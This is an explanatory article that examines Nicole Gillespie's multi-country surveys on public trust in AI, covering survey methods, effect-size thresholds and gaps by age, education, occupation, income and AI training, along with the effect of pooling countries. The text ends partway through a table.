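# Nicole Gillespie's findings on trust in AI by age, education and occupation

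## How did Gillespie's surveys measure trust in AI, and whom did they ask?

Nicole Gillespie, a management researcher, holds the Chair of Trust at the University of Melbourne's Melbourne Business School. Since 2020, she and her colleagues have run four surveys of public trust in artificial intelligence (AI), expanding from Australia alone to 47 countries. They found that younger people, university graduates and managers are more willing to trust AI, and more accepting of it, than older people, people without a degree and workers in other jobs. The value of this finding depends on what the researchers asked, whom they asked, and how big a difference had to be before they reported it.

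### The four surveys

The programme began in 2020 with a survey of Australians. A study of Australia, the United States, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom followed. Gillespie, then a professor at the University of Queensland's business school, led it with Steve Lockey and Caitlin Curtis of the same school. They surveyed more than 6,000 people, according to the university's news release *Australians lack trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

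The team conducted the five-country survey in 2020 and published the results in 2021, so published accounts date it differently. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) lists it under 2021, while *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, the University of Queensland and KPMG's summary of the next survey, describes how attitudes in the same five countries had changed since 2020.

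For the 2022 survey, the researchers questioned 17,193 people in 17 countries in September and October 2022, and they published the results in 2023. They added large emerging economies (Brazil, China, India and South Africa) to what had been a Western sample, and finished just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For the 2024 survey, they questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries from November 2024 to mid-January 2025, after generative AI, which produces text and images on request, had come into everyday use. They published those results in 2025.

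The 2024 survey drew its respondents from online panels supplied by the survey company Dynata. Between 1,001 and 1,098 people answered in each country. The researchers matched each national sample to official statistics on age, gender and region, though some countries' samples had too few people from certain groups, mostly those over 65. Because the samples are nearly equal in size, Latvia counts about as much as India in a pooled average.

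Professional translators put the questionnaire into each country's main language or languages, and separate translators translated it back into English so the team could check that the questions still matched. The researchers excluded people who finished implausibly fast, failed both attention checks, or failed one check and showed another sign of not reading, such as picking the same answer down a whole page.

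KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, helped fund the surveys and also served as an adviser. An Australian Government research grant and a KPMG grant that supported a university chair in organisational trust funded the 2022 survey. KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne funded the 2024 survey. The university researchers stated in 2022 that their team led the design, conduct, analysis and reporting of that year's survey. In 2025 they wrote that they took advice on the 2024 survey from academics and industry experts but that the research was "conducted independently by the university research team".

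The separation was looser in 2022 than that wording suggests. Ali Akbari, one of the 2023 report's five named authors, is also listed on the University of Queensland and KPMG page as a KPMG adviser. The 2025 report's five authors all belong to the university team, and Akbari appears there only among the experts thanked. KPMG has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells advice on AI to companies, which is a reason to read the recommendations about training and governance with some care. It has a much less obvious interest in whether the gap between 25-year-olds and 65-year-olds is wide or narrow.

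### What counts as trust

Gillespie and colleagues define trust in AI as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system because one expects it to work well. People make themselves vulnerable when they act on a system's recommendation or give it personal data, because they will suffer if the recommendation is wrong or the system leaks the data.

The researchers measured it with seven questions, each on a seven-point scale. All begin "How willing are you to…" and they come in three kinds:

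- relying on the system ("Rely on information or content provided by an AI system")
- giving it information about oneself so that it can perform a task
- trusting it, in so many words ("Trust AI systems")

People sometimes trust AI more in one way than in another. In healthcare, 57% were willing to share information with AI, but only 48% were willing to rely on its output. Gillespie and her colleagues attribute this gap to patients already expecting to share their details as a routine part of care.

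Gillespie's surveys count people as "willing to trust" if they choose one of the top three points on the scale, from "somewhat willing" upward. Those who choose the midpoint, "neither willing nor unwilling", count as ambivalent, and those who choose one of the three points below it count as unwilling. In the 2024 survey, 46% of people were willing, 19% ambivalent and 35% unwilling. Gillespie and her colleagues often combine the last two groups and call 54% of people "wary". This is defensible as long as the combined figure keeps that label, but it is easily misreported. The University of Melbourne's press release for the survey, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, turned the 54% into "more than half of people globally are unwilling to trust AI", although only about a third were unwilling.

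The researchers measured acceptance separately from trust, asking to what extent people accept or approve of a use of AI (not at all, slightly, moderately, highly or completely). "High acceptance" means one of the top two answers, which 33% of people chose. Another 39% answered "moderately", and the much-quoted figure that 72% of people accept AI includes them. Trust and acceptance are closely correlated (.70, where 1 would be a perfect match), but a person can approve of hospitals using AI and still not want to rely on it.

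The team measured perceived trustworthiness separately from trust, using nine further statements about whether AI systems are accurate, helpful, safe and ethically sound. More people agreed that AI is trustworthy (58%) than were willing to trust it (46%). The team's explanation is that people take a risk when they trust a system, but not when they only call it trustworthy.

All of these are statements of willingness. Respondents did not have to act on an AI system's advice or hand over real data. People who reported more trust also reported using AI more often, with a correlation of .48. This is the closest the surveys have to a check on behaviour, but AI use was also self-reported.

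### Which AI people had in mind

"AI" covers a lot, and a person may welcome it in a cancer clinic and resent it in a job interview. So the researchers did not ask everyone about the same thing. After questions on age, schooling and so on, and on what they already knew about AI, respondents read a definition and some examples: text generators, fraud detection, self-driving cars. A random draw then gave each person one of four subjects for the questions on trust and acceptance:

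- AI systems in general
- generative AI
- healthcare AI, which doctors use to inform diagnosis and treatment
- human resources AI, which managers use to inform hiring and promotion

Each person read a short description of their assigned subject before answering. The 2022 survey used slightly different subjects: AI in general, healthcare, human resources, public safety and security, and recommender systems that suggest products to consumers.

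Random assignment makes age groups easier to compare because young and old people answer about roughly the same mix of subjects. If everyone had been asked only about "AI", a 22-year-old might have pictured ChatGPT and a 70-year-old a hospital scanner, and some of the gap between their answers would have come from the difference between those products. This could still happen among the quarter of the sample who answered about AI in general.

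The headline trust figure averages answers about four subjects, so it depends on which four were chosen. In the 2024 survey, 52% of respondents were willing to trust healthcare AI, compared with 45% for AI in general, 44% for generative AI and 42% for human resources AI.

Those figures also show how the choice of cut-off affects how large a gap looks. On the seven-point scale, healthcare AI scored 4.3 on average and the other three between 3.9 and 4.0, a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 points. In percentages, the same difference becomes seven to ten percentage points. Many people answer near the middle of the scale, so a small shift moves many of them from "neither" to "somewhat willing". The researchers mostly report percentages, which are easier to read than averages but make differences look bigger.

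### Sorting people into groups

The 2024 sample divides as follows.

| Characteristic | Groups and their share |
|---|---|
| Age | 18–24 (12%), 25–44 (38%), 45–64 (32%), 65–95 (18%) |
| Education | primary (2%), some secondary (4%), secondary (23%), vocational or trade (20%), undergraduate (37%), postgraduate (14%) |
| Occupation | managers (22%), professional and skilled workers (32%), clerical, service and sales workers (31%), manual workers (14%), other (1%) |
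| Household income | low (15%), middle (72%), high (13%) |

The occupational groups follow the International Labour Organization's standard classification. They include only the 32,352 respondents with a job, about two thirds of the sample. Comparisons between occupations, such as managers and manual workers, therefore exclude retired people. The working respondents are also younger, with an average age of 41, compared with 46 for the whole sample.

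Income is the least precise of the four measures. The researchers asked people to place their household on a ladder from 1 (lowest income group) to 10 (highest) rather than report their earnings, then counted steps 1 to 3 as low, 4 to 7 as middle and 8 to 10 as high. This avoids converting 47 countries' wages into one currency, but a high-income respondent in Nigeria may well earn less than a middle-income one in Switzerland. Nearly three quarters of people put themselves in the middle group.

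Some of the 18-to-24-year-olds without a degree are still studying for one, so the group without degrees includes both people who never went to university and people who have not finished yet.

### How big a gap had to be

The researchers compared groups using one-way analysis of variance. This method splits the variation in a score, such as trust, into two parts: how far the group averages are from each other, and how far individuals are from their own group's average. If the first part is large relative to the second, knowing a person's group helps predict their score.

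Two tests then decided whether a difference went into the 2024 report. The first was statistical significance at p < .001, meaning that if the groups did not differ in the population, a gap this large would turn up by chance less than once in a thousand samples. With 48,340 people, even very small differences can pass. If the sample is split into two equal halves, a difference of three hundredths of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) is enough, though no one would notice it in daily life.

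Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge the problem and added a test of size. The measure is partial eta squared, the share of the variation in answers that goes with group membership:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{between}}}{SS_{\text{between}} + SS_{\text{within}}}$$

$SS$ is a sum of squared distances, between the groups or within them. By convention, an effect size of .01 is small, .06 is medium and .14 is large. The researchers reported a difference only if its effect size was .03 or more, so every reported difference is at least between small and medium.

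If two groups are the same size and their scores follow a bell curve, an effect of .03 means their averages differ by about a third of a standard deviation. With overall trust at 46%, roughly 53% of one group and 39% of the other would be willing to trust AI. The groups would still overlap so much that a randomly chosen person from the more trusting group would score higher than one from the other group about 60% of the time. Differences between people in the same group account for the remaining 97% of the variation.

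The threshold is a good guard against trivial differences, but it also leaves out a fair amount. A ten-point gap between two equal groups is large enough for most newspapers to report, yet it would normally fall short of .03. Small groups have to differ by more, because they contribute little to the total variation. If a group makes up a tenth of the sample, its average has to differ from everyone else's by almost six tenths of a standard deviation to reach .03. When the 2024 report doesn't mention a difference between groups, there may still be one that fell below the threshold.

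The authors did not apply the size test to changes between the 2022 and 2024 surveys. They required only p < .001 for these, because even a small shift in a whole population can be informative. A reported gap between age groups therefore had to meet a stricter test than a reported fall in trust between the surveys.

One-way analysis also looks at one characteristic at a time, so it cannot separate age from education. If younger people in a sample are more likely to have degrees, some of the age gap in trust may be due to education. The researchers adjusted for both characteristics when they compared countries, and the differences between countries remained. The one-way comparisons do not adjust age gaps for education or education gaps for age.

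## How large are the gaps between groups?

The gaps in trust by age and education are moderate. The youngest and oldest adults differ by 9 percentage points in the 2022 survey and 13 in the 2024 survey. People with and without a degree differ by 14 points in 2022 and 13 in 2024. The gap between managers and manual workers is larger, at 22 to 24 points. The widest gap, 37 points in 2024, is between people who place their household in a high income group and those who place it in a low one.

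### Age, education and occupation

The 2022 survey gave these results:

| Group (2022 survey) | Willing to trust AI (%) | High acceptance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–39 | 42 | 40 |
| Aged 40–55 | 37 | 31 |
| Aged 56 and over | 33 | 22 |
| University degree | 46 | 40 |
| No degree | 32 | 27 |
| Managers | 54 | 48 |
| Professional and skilled workers | 42 | 37 |
| Clerical, service and sales workers | 37 | 31 |
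| Manual workers | 32 | 27 |

Managers were the only group in which most people were willing to trust AI. They were 12 points above professional and skilled workers, who were 10 points above manual workers, so much of the gap between occupations is between managers and everyone else. Age made less difference to trust than having a degree did. The youngest and oldest groups differed by 18 points in their acceptance of AI, twice the difference in their trust.

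For 2024, Gillespie and colleagues broke down the same two measures by age, education, income and AI training:

| Group (2024 survey) | Willing to trust AI (%) | High acceptance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 51 | 42 |
| Aged 35–54 | 48 | 35 |
| Aged 55 and over | 38 | 24 |
| University degree | 52 | 40 |
| No degree | 39 | 26 |
| High household income | 69 | 61 |
| Middle household income | 45 | 32 |
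| Low household income | 32 | 20 |
| AI training | 60 | 50 |
| No AI training | 37 | 23 |

The age bands differ from those of 2022, so the age rows of the two tables don't line up exactly.

In 2024, the main age gap was between people aged 55 and over and everyone younger. People aged 35 to 54 were nearly as willing to trust AI as people under 35, but willingness was ten points lower in the oldest group. Even among the under-35s, about half were unwilling to trust AI or ambivalent about it.

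The 2024 comparison by occupation covers trust in AI at work, which the researchers asked about separately. Among managers, 65% were willing to trust AI at work, compared with 53% of professional and skilled workers, 48% of clerical, service and sales workers, and 41% of manual workers. The largest gap between adjacent groups is again the one just below managers. These figures don't continue the 2022 series, which covers trust in AI in society.

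The other gaps hardly change in the workplace. Among employees, 58% of graduates and 44% of non-graduates were willing to trust AI at work, as were 57% of the youngest age group, 52% of the middle group and 44% of the oldest. Even without retired people, the gap between the youngest and oldest groups is 13 points.

Groups differ much more in how often they use AI than in whether they trust it. In the 2024 survey, 84% of people under 35 said they deliberately used AI tools at least every few months, compared with 44% of people aged 55 and over. This 40-point gap is three times the gap in trust. At work, 77% of managers and 34% of manual workers used AI that often, a gap of 43 points, compared with 24 points for trust.

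Young people's heavy use of AI is a poor guide to how far they trust it. Among under-35s, 84% use AI but only 51% are willing to trust it, so at least 33% use AI without being willing to trust the kind they were asked about. That kind was sometimes healthcare or hiring software, which most of them don't use. Among people aged 55 and over, the minimum is 6%.

### Income, AI training and gender

Gillespie and colleagues found that income and AI training "consistently have the strongest effects" of the characteristics they examined. They defined AI training broadly, as training at work, formal or informal training elsewhere, or a university course related to AI, such as computer science or data analytics. Of the people surveyed, 39% reported having at least one of these.

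The researchers describe people with AI training as almost twice as likely to trust and accept AI as people without it. Trained people were 1.6 times as likely to trust AI and 2.2 times as likely to report high acceptance, based on the researchers' percentages. High-income people were about twice as likely as low-income people to trust AI and three times as likely to report high acceptance.

The gap in willingness to trust AI is larger by income than by training, at 37 percentage points against 23, but the income figure compares only the two ends of the scale, small groups that make up 13% and 15% of the sample. When the high-income group is compared with everyone else combined, of whom about 43% were willing to trust AI, the gap falls to 26 points.

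A fairer comparison takes account of group size, as the researchers' effect size does. The published percentages are enough for a rough estimate. Suppose that trust scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group. If 52% of graduates are above the cut-off for "willing", their average must be 0.05 standard deviations above it. If 39% of non-graduates are above it, their average must be 0.28 below. The two averages are then $d = 0.33$ standard deviations apart. For two groups that make up shares $p$ and $1-p$ of the sample, the effect size is

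$$\eta^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{1 + p(1-p)\,d^2}$$

With graduates at 51% of the sample, this gives about .03. The same method gives the following estimates:

| Characteristic (2024 survey) | Estimated effect size, trust | Estimated effect size, high acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| AI training | .08 | .11 |
| Income | .06 | .08 |
| University degree | .03 | .04 |
| Age (assuming three bands of equal size) | .02 | .04 |

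AI training predicts a person's trust slightly better than income does, and both predict it at least twice as well as having a degree or being in a particular age group. By the usual convention, training and income have medium effects on trust, while age and education have small ones. The estimate for age is a little under .03, the minimum the researchers required to report a difference. The true figure may well be higher, because they used average scores, which these percentages only approximate. Still, the age gap is probably close to the smallest they would have reported.

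The gaps overlap and can't be added together, since the same person may be young, well paid, university-educated and trained in AI.

Gender is the exception. The researchers found no differences between men and women on any key indicator or in AI use or attitudes at work, meaning none large enough to pass their size test. Their charts of trust by group leave out gender, so the actual gap could be zero or several points, but it is very unlikely to be as large as the gaps for income or AI training.

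### What a gap means for two people

Draw one graduate and one non-graduate at random from the 2024 sample. The chance that the graduate is willing to trust AI is 52%, and the chance that the non-graduate is not is 61%. Multiplying these gives the chance that only the graduate is willing, and the other combinations work the same way:

| Outcome | Calculation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the graduate is willing to trust AI | .52 × .61 | 32% |
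| Only the non-graduate is willing | .48 × .39 | 19% |
| Both are willing | .52 × .39 | 20% |
| Neither is willing | .48 × .61 | 29% |

The two people give the same answer in half of the pairs. If education made no difference, and about 46% of each group were willing to trust AI, they would also give the same answer in half of the pairs, and each would be the only willing one in a quarter. Instead, the graduate is the only willing one in 32% of pairs and the non-graduate in 19%. Anyone who guessed that the graduate was the more trusting of the two would be wrong, or would find no difference, about two times in three.

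Income is a better predictor of willingness to trust AI. When a high-income person is paired with a low-income person, only the high-income person is willing to trust AI in 47% of pairs, and only the low-income person is in 10%. The two still give the same answer in 43% of pairs.

### Benefits and jobs

The groups that trust AI more also expect more from it. In the 2024 survey, 90% of high-income people expected AI to bring a range of benefits, compared with 83% of middle-income and 74% of low-income people. The figure was 89% among people with AI training and 79% among those without it. Gillespie and colleagues singled out only income and training on this question, so any differences by age or education were probably smaller.

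Low-income people are far from dismissive of AI. Three quarters of them expect benefits, yet only a third are willing to trust it.

The differences are somewhat larger for benefits that people say they have already seen. The researchers put this question only to people who had experience of the kind of AI they were assigned. Among those people, 80% with high incomes reported benefits, compared with 72% with middle incomes and 60% with low incomes. For AI training, the figures were 79% with and 63% without. Some benefits divided people more than others:

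- Better decision-making: 80% of high-income people had experienced it, and 59% of low-income people.
- More creativity: 76% of people with AI training, and 54% of those without.
- Lower costs or better use of resources: 75% with training, and 53% without.

Managers reported the most gains from AI at work of any occupational group. Three quarters of them said AI had made work more efficient, compared with 55% to 67% in other occupations. The gap was wider for revenue, with 59% of managers saying AI had increased revenue-generating activity, compared with 40% to 43% of other workers. Managers are often better placed than, say, warehouse workers to see revenue figures, which may explain part of this gap.

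The published figures on jobs appear to contain an error. According to the text, 65% of managers and between 36% and 56% of workers in other occupations agree that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates. But only 29% of all employees agreed, and an overall figure can't be lower than the figure for every group in it. For a neighbouring statement, that AI will change how people do their daily work, the overall figure is too high: 54% of all employees agreed, but the text gives 41% for managers and 21% to 29% for the others.

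Swapping the two sets of numbers solves both problems. On that reading, 41% of managers expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, compared with 21% to 29% of other workers, and 65% expect their daily work to change. The income figures for job creation are consistent with the total as printed: 54% of high-income employees expect more jobs, compared with 26% of middle-income and 17% of low-income employees.

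### Risks and regulation

Unlike trust, concern about negative outcomes from AI was consistent across all the groups Gillespie and colleagues compared, as was experience of those outcomes. In *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) found that 79% of people were concerned, with worries ranging from lost privacy and cyberattacks to inaccurate results and job losses. About 43% reported experiencing or witnessing such outcomes.

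In the 2022 survey, the more trusting groups also reported more positive emotions about AI, but not fewer negative ones.

A 60-year-old on a low income is about as concerned about AI's risks as a 30-year-old on a high income, but expects less benefit from AI and has seen less. These results suggest that the gap in trust has more to do with perceived benefits than with fear. If that is right, there is little reason to think the gap would close if someone reassured older or poorer people about the risks. Showing them something useful that AI could do for them looks more promising, though a survey taken at one moment can't establish that it would work.

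Groups with similar worries about AI differ on whether it needs regulation. In the 2024 survey, 61% of the youngest group thought regulation was necessary, compared with 70% of the middle group and 79% of people aged 55 and over. Among high-income people, 54% thought so, compared with 72% to 75% of middle- and low-income people. People with AI training were also less likely than others to think so. Support for regulation is therefore weakest in the groups that trust AI most, but most young and high-income people still think it is necessary.

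Income groups differ more over whether current regulation of AI is sufficient than over trust itself. Of high-income people, 69% thought it sufficient, compared with 28% of low-income people, a gap of 41 points. Younger people and people with AI training were also more likely to be satisfied with the rules. High-income people seem to worry about the same things as everyone else but are much more confident that someone already has them under control.

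## Do the gaps hold across countries and from one survey to the next?

The gaps hold in most countries, but not all. In the 2022 survey, younger people were more willing to trust AI than older people in most of the 17 countries, and by a wide margin in the United States and Australia. In China and South Korea, older people were more trusting. The global report on the 2024 survey compares age, education and occupational groups only for all 47 countries together, and these pooled figures probably overstate the age and education gaps in a typical country. But the order of the groups was the same in both surveys.

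### Australia, South Korea and China

In Australia, 42% of younger people and 25% of older people were willing to trust AI in 2022, as were 42% of graduates and 27% of people without a degree. The gaps were wider than those for the 17 countries together, at 17 points rather than 9 for age and 15 rather than 14 for education. Differences between countries can't have produced the Australian gaps, since they are within a single country.

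South Korea had an even wider age gap, in the opposite direction. Only 23% of people under 40 (Generation Z and Millennials) were willing to trust AI, compared with 44% of Baby Boomers and older people. The survey included about 1,000 people per country. If each of these age groups had about 300 members, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about seven points either way, far smaller than the 21-point gap.

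The reversal appears in both an advanced economy, South Korea, and an emerging one, China. Gillespie's team uses the International Monetary Fund's classification of economies.

It is unclear whether the reversal lasted. For the 2024 survey, Gillespie and colleagues also published a two-page profile of each country. Their summary of the contents lists topics such as trust, acceptance, AI literacy and workplace adoption, but doesn't mention differences by age or education. The national averages don't show whether the reversal lasted either. South Korea's score for willingness to rely on AI was 4.1 out of 7 in both surveys, while China's fell from 5.3 to 4.9. South Korea's unchanged average is consistent with a lasting reversal, but equally consistent with young Koreans having become more trusting and older Koreans less so.

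Differences between countries are larger than most differences between age groups. In the 2022 survey, the University of Queensland and KPMG reported that 16% of Finns were willing to trust AI, compared with 34% of Australians, 56% of Brazilians and 67% of Chinese people. Even young Australians were less willing to trust AI than the average Brazilian. In the 2024 survey, 57% of people in the 17 emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in the 30 advanced ones. That 18-point gap is wider than the pooled gap for age or education.

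### How pooling countries can create a gap

Respondents in the emerging economies trust AI more than those in the other countries, and they also tend to be younger and more likely to have a degree. Pooling all the countries can therefore make graduates look more trusting than non-graduates even if education makes no difference within any country, because a larger share of the graduates come from high-trust countries.

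Suppose a survey samples 100 people in each of two countries. In country A, 75% are willing to trust AI and 87% have a degree. In country B, 35% are willing and 31% have a degree. Within each country, graduates and non-graduates are equally willing to trust AI.

| | Country A | Country B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 87 | 31 | 118 |
| Graduates willing to trust AI | 65 | 11 | 76 (64%) |
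| Non-graduates | 13 | 69 | 82 |
| Non-graduates willing to trust AI | 10 | 24 | 34 (41%) |

The pooled figures show an education gap of 23 points, although neither country has one. The trust levels are made up for the example, but the shares of graduates come from the Indian and German samples in the 2024 survey.

India and Germany are an extreme pair, so the effect across all 47 countries must be smaller. Gillespie and colleagues published each country's average trust score and its share of graduates, which is enough to estimate it. Suppose that every respondent had exactly the average score of their own country, with or without a degree. Because the national samples are nearly equal in size, the pooled education gap would then be

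$$\text{gap from country mix} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(g,t)}{\bar g\,(1-\bar g)}$$

where $g$ is a country's share of graduates, $t$ is its average trust score, and $\bar g$ is the share of graduates in the whole sample. The covariance is positive when countries with more graduates also have higher trust.

On these figures, graduates would average 4.15 on the seven-point scale and non-graduates 3.96, a gap of 0.19 points. Emerging economies score 0.64 points higher than advanced ones, and the share of their people willing to trust AI is 18 percentage points higher. At that rate, a gap of 0.19 points corresponds to a difference of about 5 percentage points in the share willing to trust AI.

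So about 5 of the 13 points in the pooled education gap could come from the mix of countries. The other 8 or so would be the average gap between graduates and non-graduates in the same country.

The age gap also partly reflects the mix of countries. Japan supplied over 300 people aged 65 or over, about a third of its sample, while the United Arab Emirates supplied about ten, or 1% of its sample. Japan's average trust score was 3.5 and the Emirates' was 4.8. If everyone had their own country's average score, 18-to-24-year-olds would average 4.17 and people aged 65 and over 3.91. The published trust figures use broader age bands, and the mix of countries accounts for roughly 5 of the 13 points between people under 35 and those 55 and over.

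A gap of 8 percentage points is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Between two groups of equal size, that gives an effect size of about .01, well under the researchers' minimum of .03. But 8 points is an average. The gaps were about twice as wide in Australia, and other countries could have no gap or a reversed one.

Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for age and education when they compared countries, but they don't describe comparing age or education groups while holding country constant. Anyone with the raw data could do this for education by comparing graduates with non-graduates within each country and averaging the 47 results.

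The mix of countries could also affect the occupation gap, but the size of that effect can't be estimated because the published figures don't include the share of managers in each country. Trust in AI at work averaged 63% in emerging economies and 45% in advanced ones, and ranged from 31% in Japan to 81% in India and Nigeria. High-trust countries may also be overrepresented among workers. In the Emirates sample, 89% of people had a job, compared with 50% in Belgium and Finland, so the Emirates contributed nearly twice as many workers as either. But to explain the whole 24-point gap between managers and manual workers, the mix of countries would need to have about five times the effect it has on the education gap.

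### Who was missing from the samples

The researchers had trouble finding enough people over 65 in eight countries: China, Egypt, Greece, Israel, Lithuania, Portugal, Slovenia and Türkiye. The shortfall was largest in Slovenia, where this age group was 11% of the sample instead of the intended 27%. In China it was 10% instead of 17%. In Costa Rica, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, only 1% of the sample was 65 or over, which is about ten people per country and too few to draw conclusions about older residents.

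Online panels exclude people who don't use the internet, so panel members in their seventies are probably more comfortable with technology than most people their age. If that makes them more willing to trust AI, the true age gap is wider than the one the survey measured.

This could also help explain the reversal in China. In the 2024 survey, the Chinese respondents were more urban than the general population, and 76% of them had a degree. The researchers used the same sampling method in 2022, so the older Chinese respondents in that survey may have been unusually educated and urban. This explanation fits South Korea less well, because the researchers reported no shortage of older respondents there in 2024.

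Samples from emerging economies generally overrepresented graduates, who made up 82% of the samples in Egypt and the Emirates, 78% in Nigeria and 87% in India. The Indian sample had only about 130 people without a degree, so a trust figure for that group would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. Even a precise estimate of India's education gap would compare graduates only with the few non-graduates who had joined an online panel, and would leave out most Indians who never went to university.

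In most advanced economies, the samples had roughly the same share of graduates as the population and usually included enough older people. The gaps between groups are therefore easier to interpret in countries such as Australia, Germany and the United States than in India or Egypt.

### From 2022 to 2024

Seventeen countries took part in both surveys. To compare them over time, Gillespie and colleagues used only the three subjects covered in both and questions that were the same or nearly the same. Average willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0. The researchers found no clear difference between advanced and emerging economies in how attitudes had changed.

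Yet the published percentages rose by 6 points among graduates and 7 among people without a degree. The extra countries explain little of this, since the average trust score in 2024 was 4.0 in the original 17 countries and 4.1 across all 47.

A change in how the team turned scores into percentages is a more likely explanation, though the different AI uses may have contributed. In 2022, Estonia had an average score of 4.1, and 26% of people there were willing to trust AI. In 2024, the whole sample had the same average, but 46% were willing. The choice of questions may also matter. Among Brazilians, trust in AI at work in 2022 was 70% in that year's country findings but 77% in the later comparison.

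The levels in the two surveys therefore shouldn't be compared directly, and a difference in percentage points can also change when the cut-off moves. Converting each gap to standard deviations, by the same bell-curve method used for the effect sizes, makes the comparison fairer:

| Gap in willingness to trust AI | 2022 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest and oldest age groups | 9 points (0.24 SD) | 13 points (0.33 SD) |
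| Graduates and non-graduates | 14 points (0.37 SD) | 13 points (0.33 SD) |
| Managers and manual workers | 22 points (0.57 SD) | 24 points (0.61 SD), AI at work only |

The education gap hardly changed. The gap between managers and manual workers also looks stable, but the 2024 figure covers only AI at work, so we can say only that managers were clearly more trusting in both surveys.

The apparently wider age gap in 2024 isn't good evidence that trust among young and old people has diverged, because the survey changed. The youngest group included people up to age 39 in 2022 but only up to 34 in 2024, so the researchers were comparing the oldest people with a younger group. They also added generative AI, which young people use more, and emerging economies went from 4 of the 17 countries surveyed to 17 of 47.

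Pooling countries affects the results of both surveys. If the education calculation is repeated for the 17 countries surveyed in 2022, using their 2024 scores and shares of graduates, the mix of countries alone produces a gap of 6 to 7 points. The education gap may have been nearly the same in both surveys partly because both samples combined highly educated, high-trust countries such as India and China with less trusting ones such as Germany and Finland.

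### An independent poll

If two surveys by the same team using the same method agree, the result is repeatable. But both surveys could share a problem that this agreement wouldn't reveal, so polls by other organisations are a better test.

The communications firm Edelman (2025) polled people in Brazil, China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in November 2025. It mainly asked whether they embrace the growing use of AI, which is closer to acceptance than to trust. Acceptance and trust were also correlated in this poll. In the United States, 43% of people who trusted AI embraced its growing use, compared with 3% of those who distrusted it.

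The differences between countries match those in Gillespie's surveys. In China, 54% of people embraced the growing use of AI, compared with 35% in Brazil and 16% to 18% in the other three countries. Gillespie and colleagues also cite a survey by Ipsos and Google that found more positive attitudes in emerging economies.

Edelman also found an income gap. On average, 54% of low-income people thought that people like them would be left behind by generative AI, compared with 44% of middle-income and 31% of high-income people. The gap between middle- and high-income people was much smaller in the United States, where 50% and 47% expected to be left behind. As with age in South Korea, a gap that is clear on average can be weak or absent in a particular country.

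Among employees who manage other people, 63% used AI regularly at work, compared with about a quarter of other employees. These figures support the finding that managers use AI more, but they don't measure trust.

Edelman's ten main findings include nothing on age, so they leave open whether younger people are still the more trusting.

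## Why do some groups trust AI more, and who might be left behind?

Gillespie and her co-authors think that younger people, graduates, high earners and people with AI training are better placed to benefit from AI because they have more resources and more AI literacy, meaning knowledge of AI and the ability to use it. In their statistical models, literacy is closely linked to whether people use AI at work, but only weakly to whether they trust it. Confidence in laws and institutions is linked much more strongly to trust. The evidence that people are being left behind is clearest for low earners and people without AI training, and weaker for older people and non-graduates.

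### Who knows about AI

The researchers measured literacy mainly by asking people to rate their own knowledge of AI and their ability to use it effectively and responsibly. They also asked about training, and tested whether people knew that social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition use AI. In the 2024 survey, Gillespie and colleagues found these differences:

| Group (2024 survey) | Has AI training (%) | At least moderate AI knowledge (%) | Feels able to use AI (%) |
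|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 56 | 71 | 72 |
| Aged 35–54 | 41 | 54 | 63 |
| Aged 55 and over | 20 | 33 | 44 |
| University degree | 50 | 60 | 66 |
| No degree | 27 | 44 | 52 |
| High household income | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Middle household income | 38 | 51 | 59 |
| Low household income | 18 | 33 | 44 |

High earners are nearly four times as likely as low earners to have AI training, and 92% of them said they were interested in learning more, compared with 42% of low earners. People rated their own knowledge and ability, so some of the gap in those ratings may reflect differences in confidence.

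Training could explain much of the age gap in trust. People with AI training were 23 percentage points more likely to be willing to trust AI than people without it. If training made that much difference at every age, the 36-point training gap between the youngest and oldest groups would produce about 8 points of the 13-point trust gap. By the same calculation, training would explain 5 points of the 13-point education gap and 12 points of the 37-point income gap. These are probably overestimates, because trained people are also richer and more likely to live in emerging economies, where trust is higher anyway.

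### What predicts trust

To compare possible reasons for trusting AI, the researchers used structural equation modelling, which estimates several linked regressions at once and allows for measurement error. They tested four predictors:

- institutions: believing that current laws make AI safe, and having confidence in governments, companies, universities and health organisations to use it in the public interest
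- expected benefits
- AI literacy
- concern about risks

"Trust" is broader here than in the percentages by group, because it combines willingness to trust AI with the belief that AI is trustworthy. With every variable measured in standard deviations, the result for trust was

$$T = .62\,I + .23\,B + .11\,L - .08\,R + \text{error}$$

where $I$ is confidence in institutions, $B$ expected benefits, $L$ literacy and $R$ concern about risks. If two people differ by one standard deviation in their confidence in institutions but match on the other three, the model predicts a difference of .62 standard deviations in their trust. The same difference in literacy predicts only .11.

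Trust in turn predicts acceptance, with a coefficient of .43. Each of the four predictors also has a direct link to acceptance. Multiplying a predictor's effect on trust by .43 and adding its direct effect gives its total effect on acceptance:

| Predictor | Effect on trust | Direct effect on acceptance | Total effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in institutions | .62 | .17 | .44 |
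| Expected benefits | .23 | .22 | .32 |
| AI literacy | .11 | .12 | .17 |
| Concern about risks | −.08 | −.05 | −.08 |

The model accounts for 79% of the variation in trust and 72% of the variation in acceptance. Having a degree has almost no direct effect on acceptance (.03 at most) once the model includes people's attitudes and AI literacy. Graduates seem to accept AI more because they differ from other people in things like knowledge and expected benefits.

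A rough calculation shows what this means for the income gap. The percentages of high and low earners who gave each answer can be converted into standard deviations, by the bell-curve method used for the trust gaps, and then multiplied by the model's coefficients:

| Difference between high and low earners | Size (SD) | Coefficient | Predicted trust gap (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking current regulation is sufficient | 1.08 | .62 | 0.67 |
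| Expecting benefits | 0.64 | .23 | 0.15 |
| AI knowledge | 1.28 | .11 | 0.14 |
| Concern about risks | about 0 | −.08 | about 0 |

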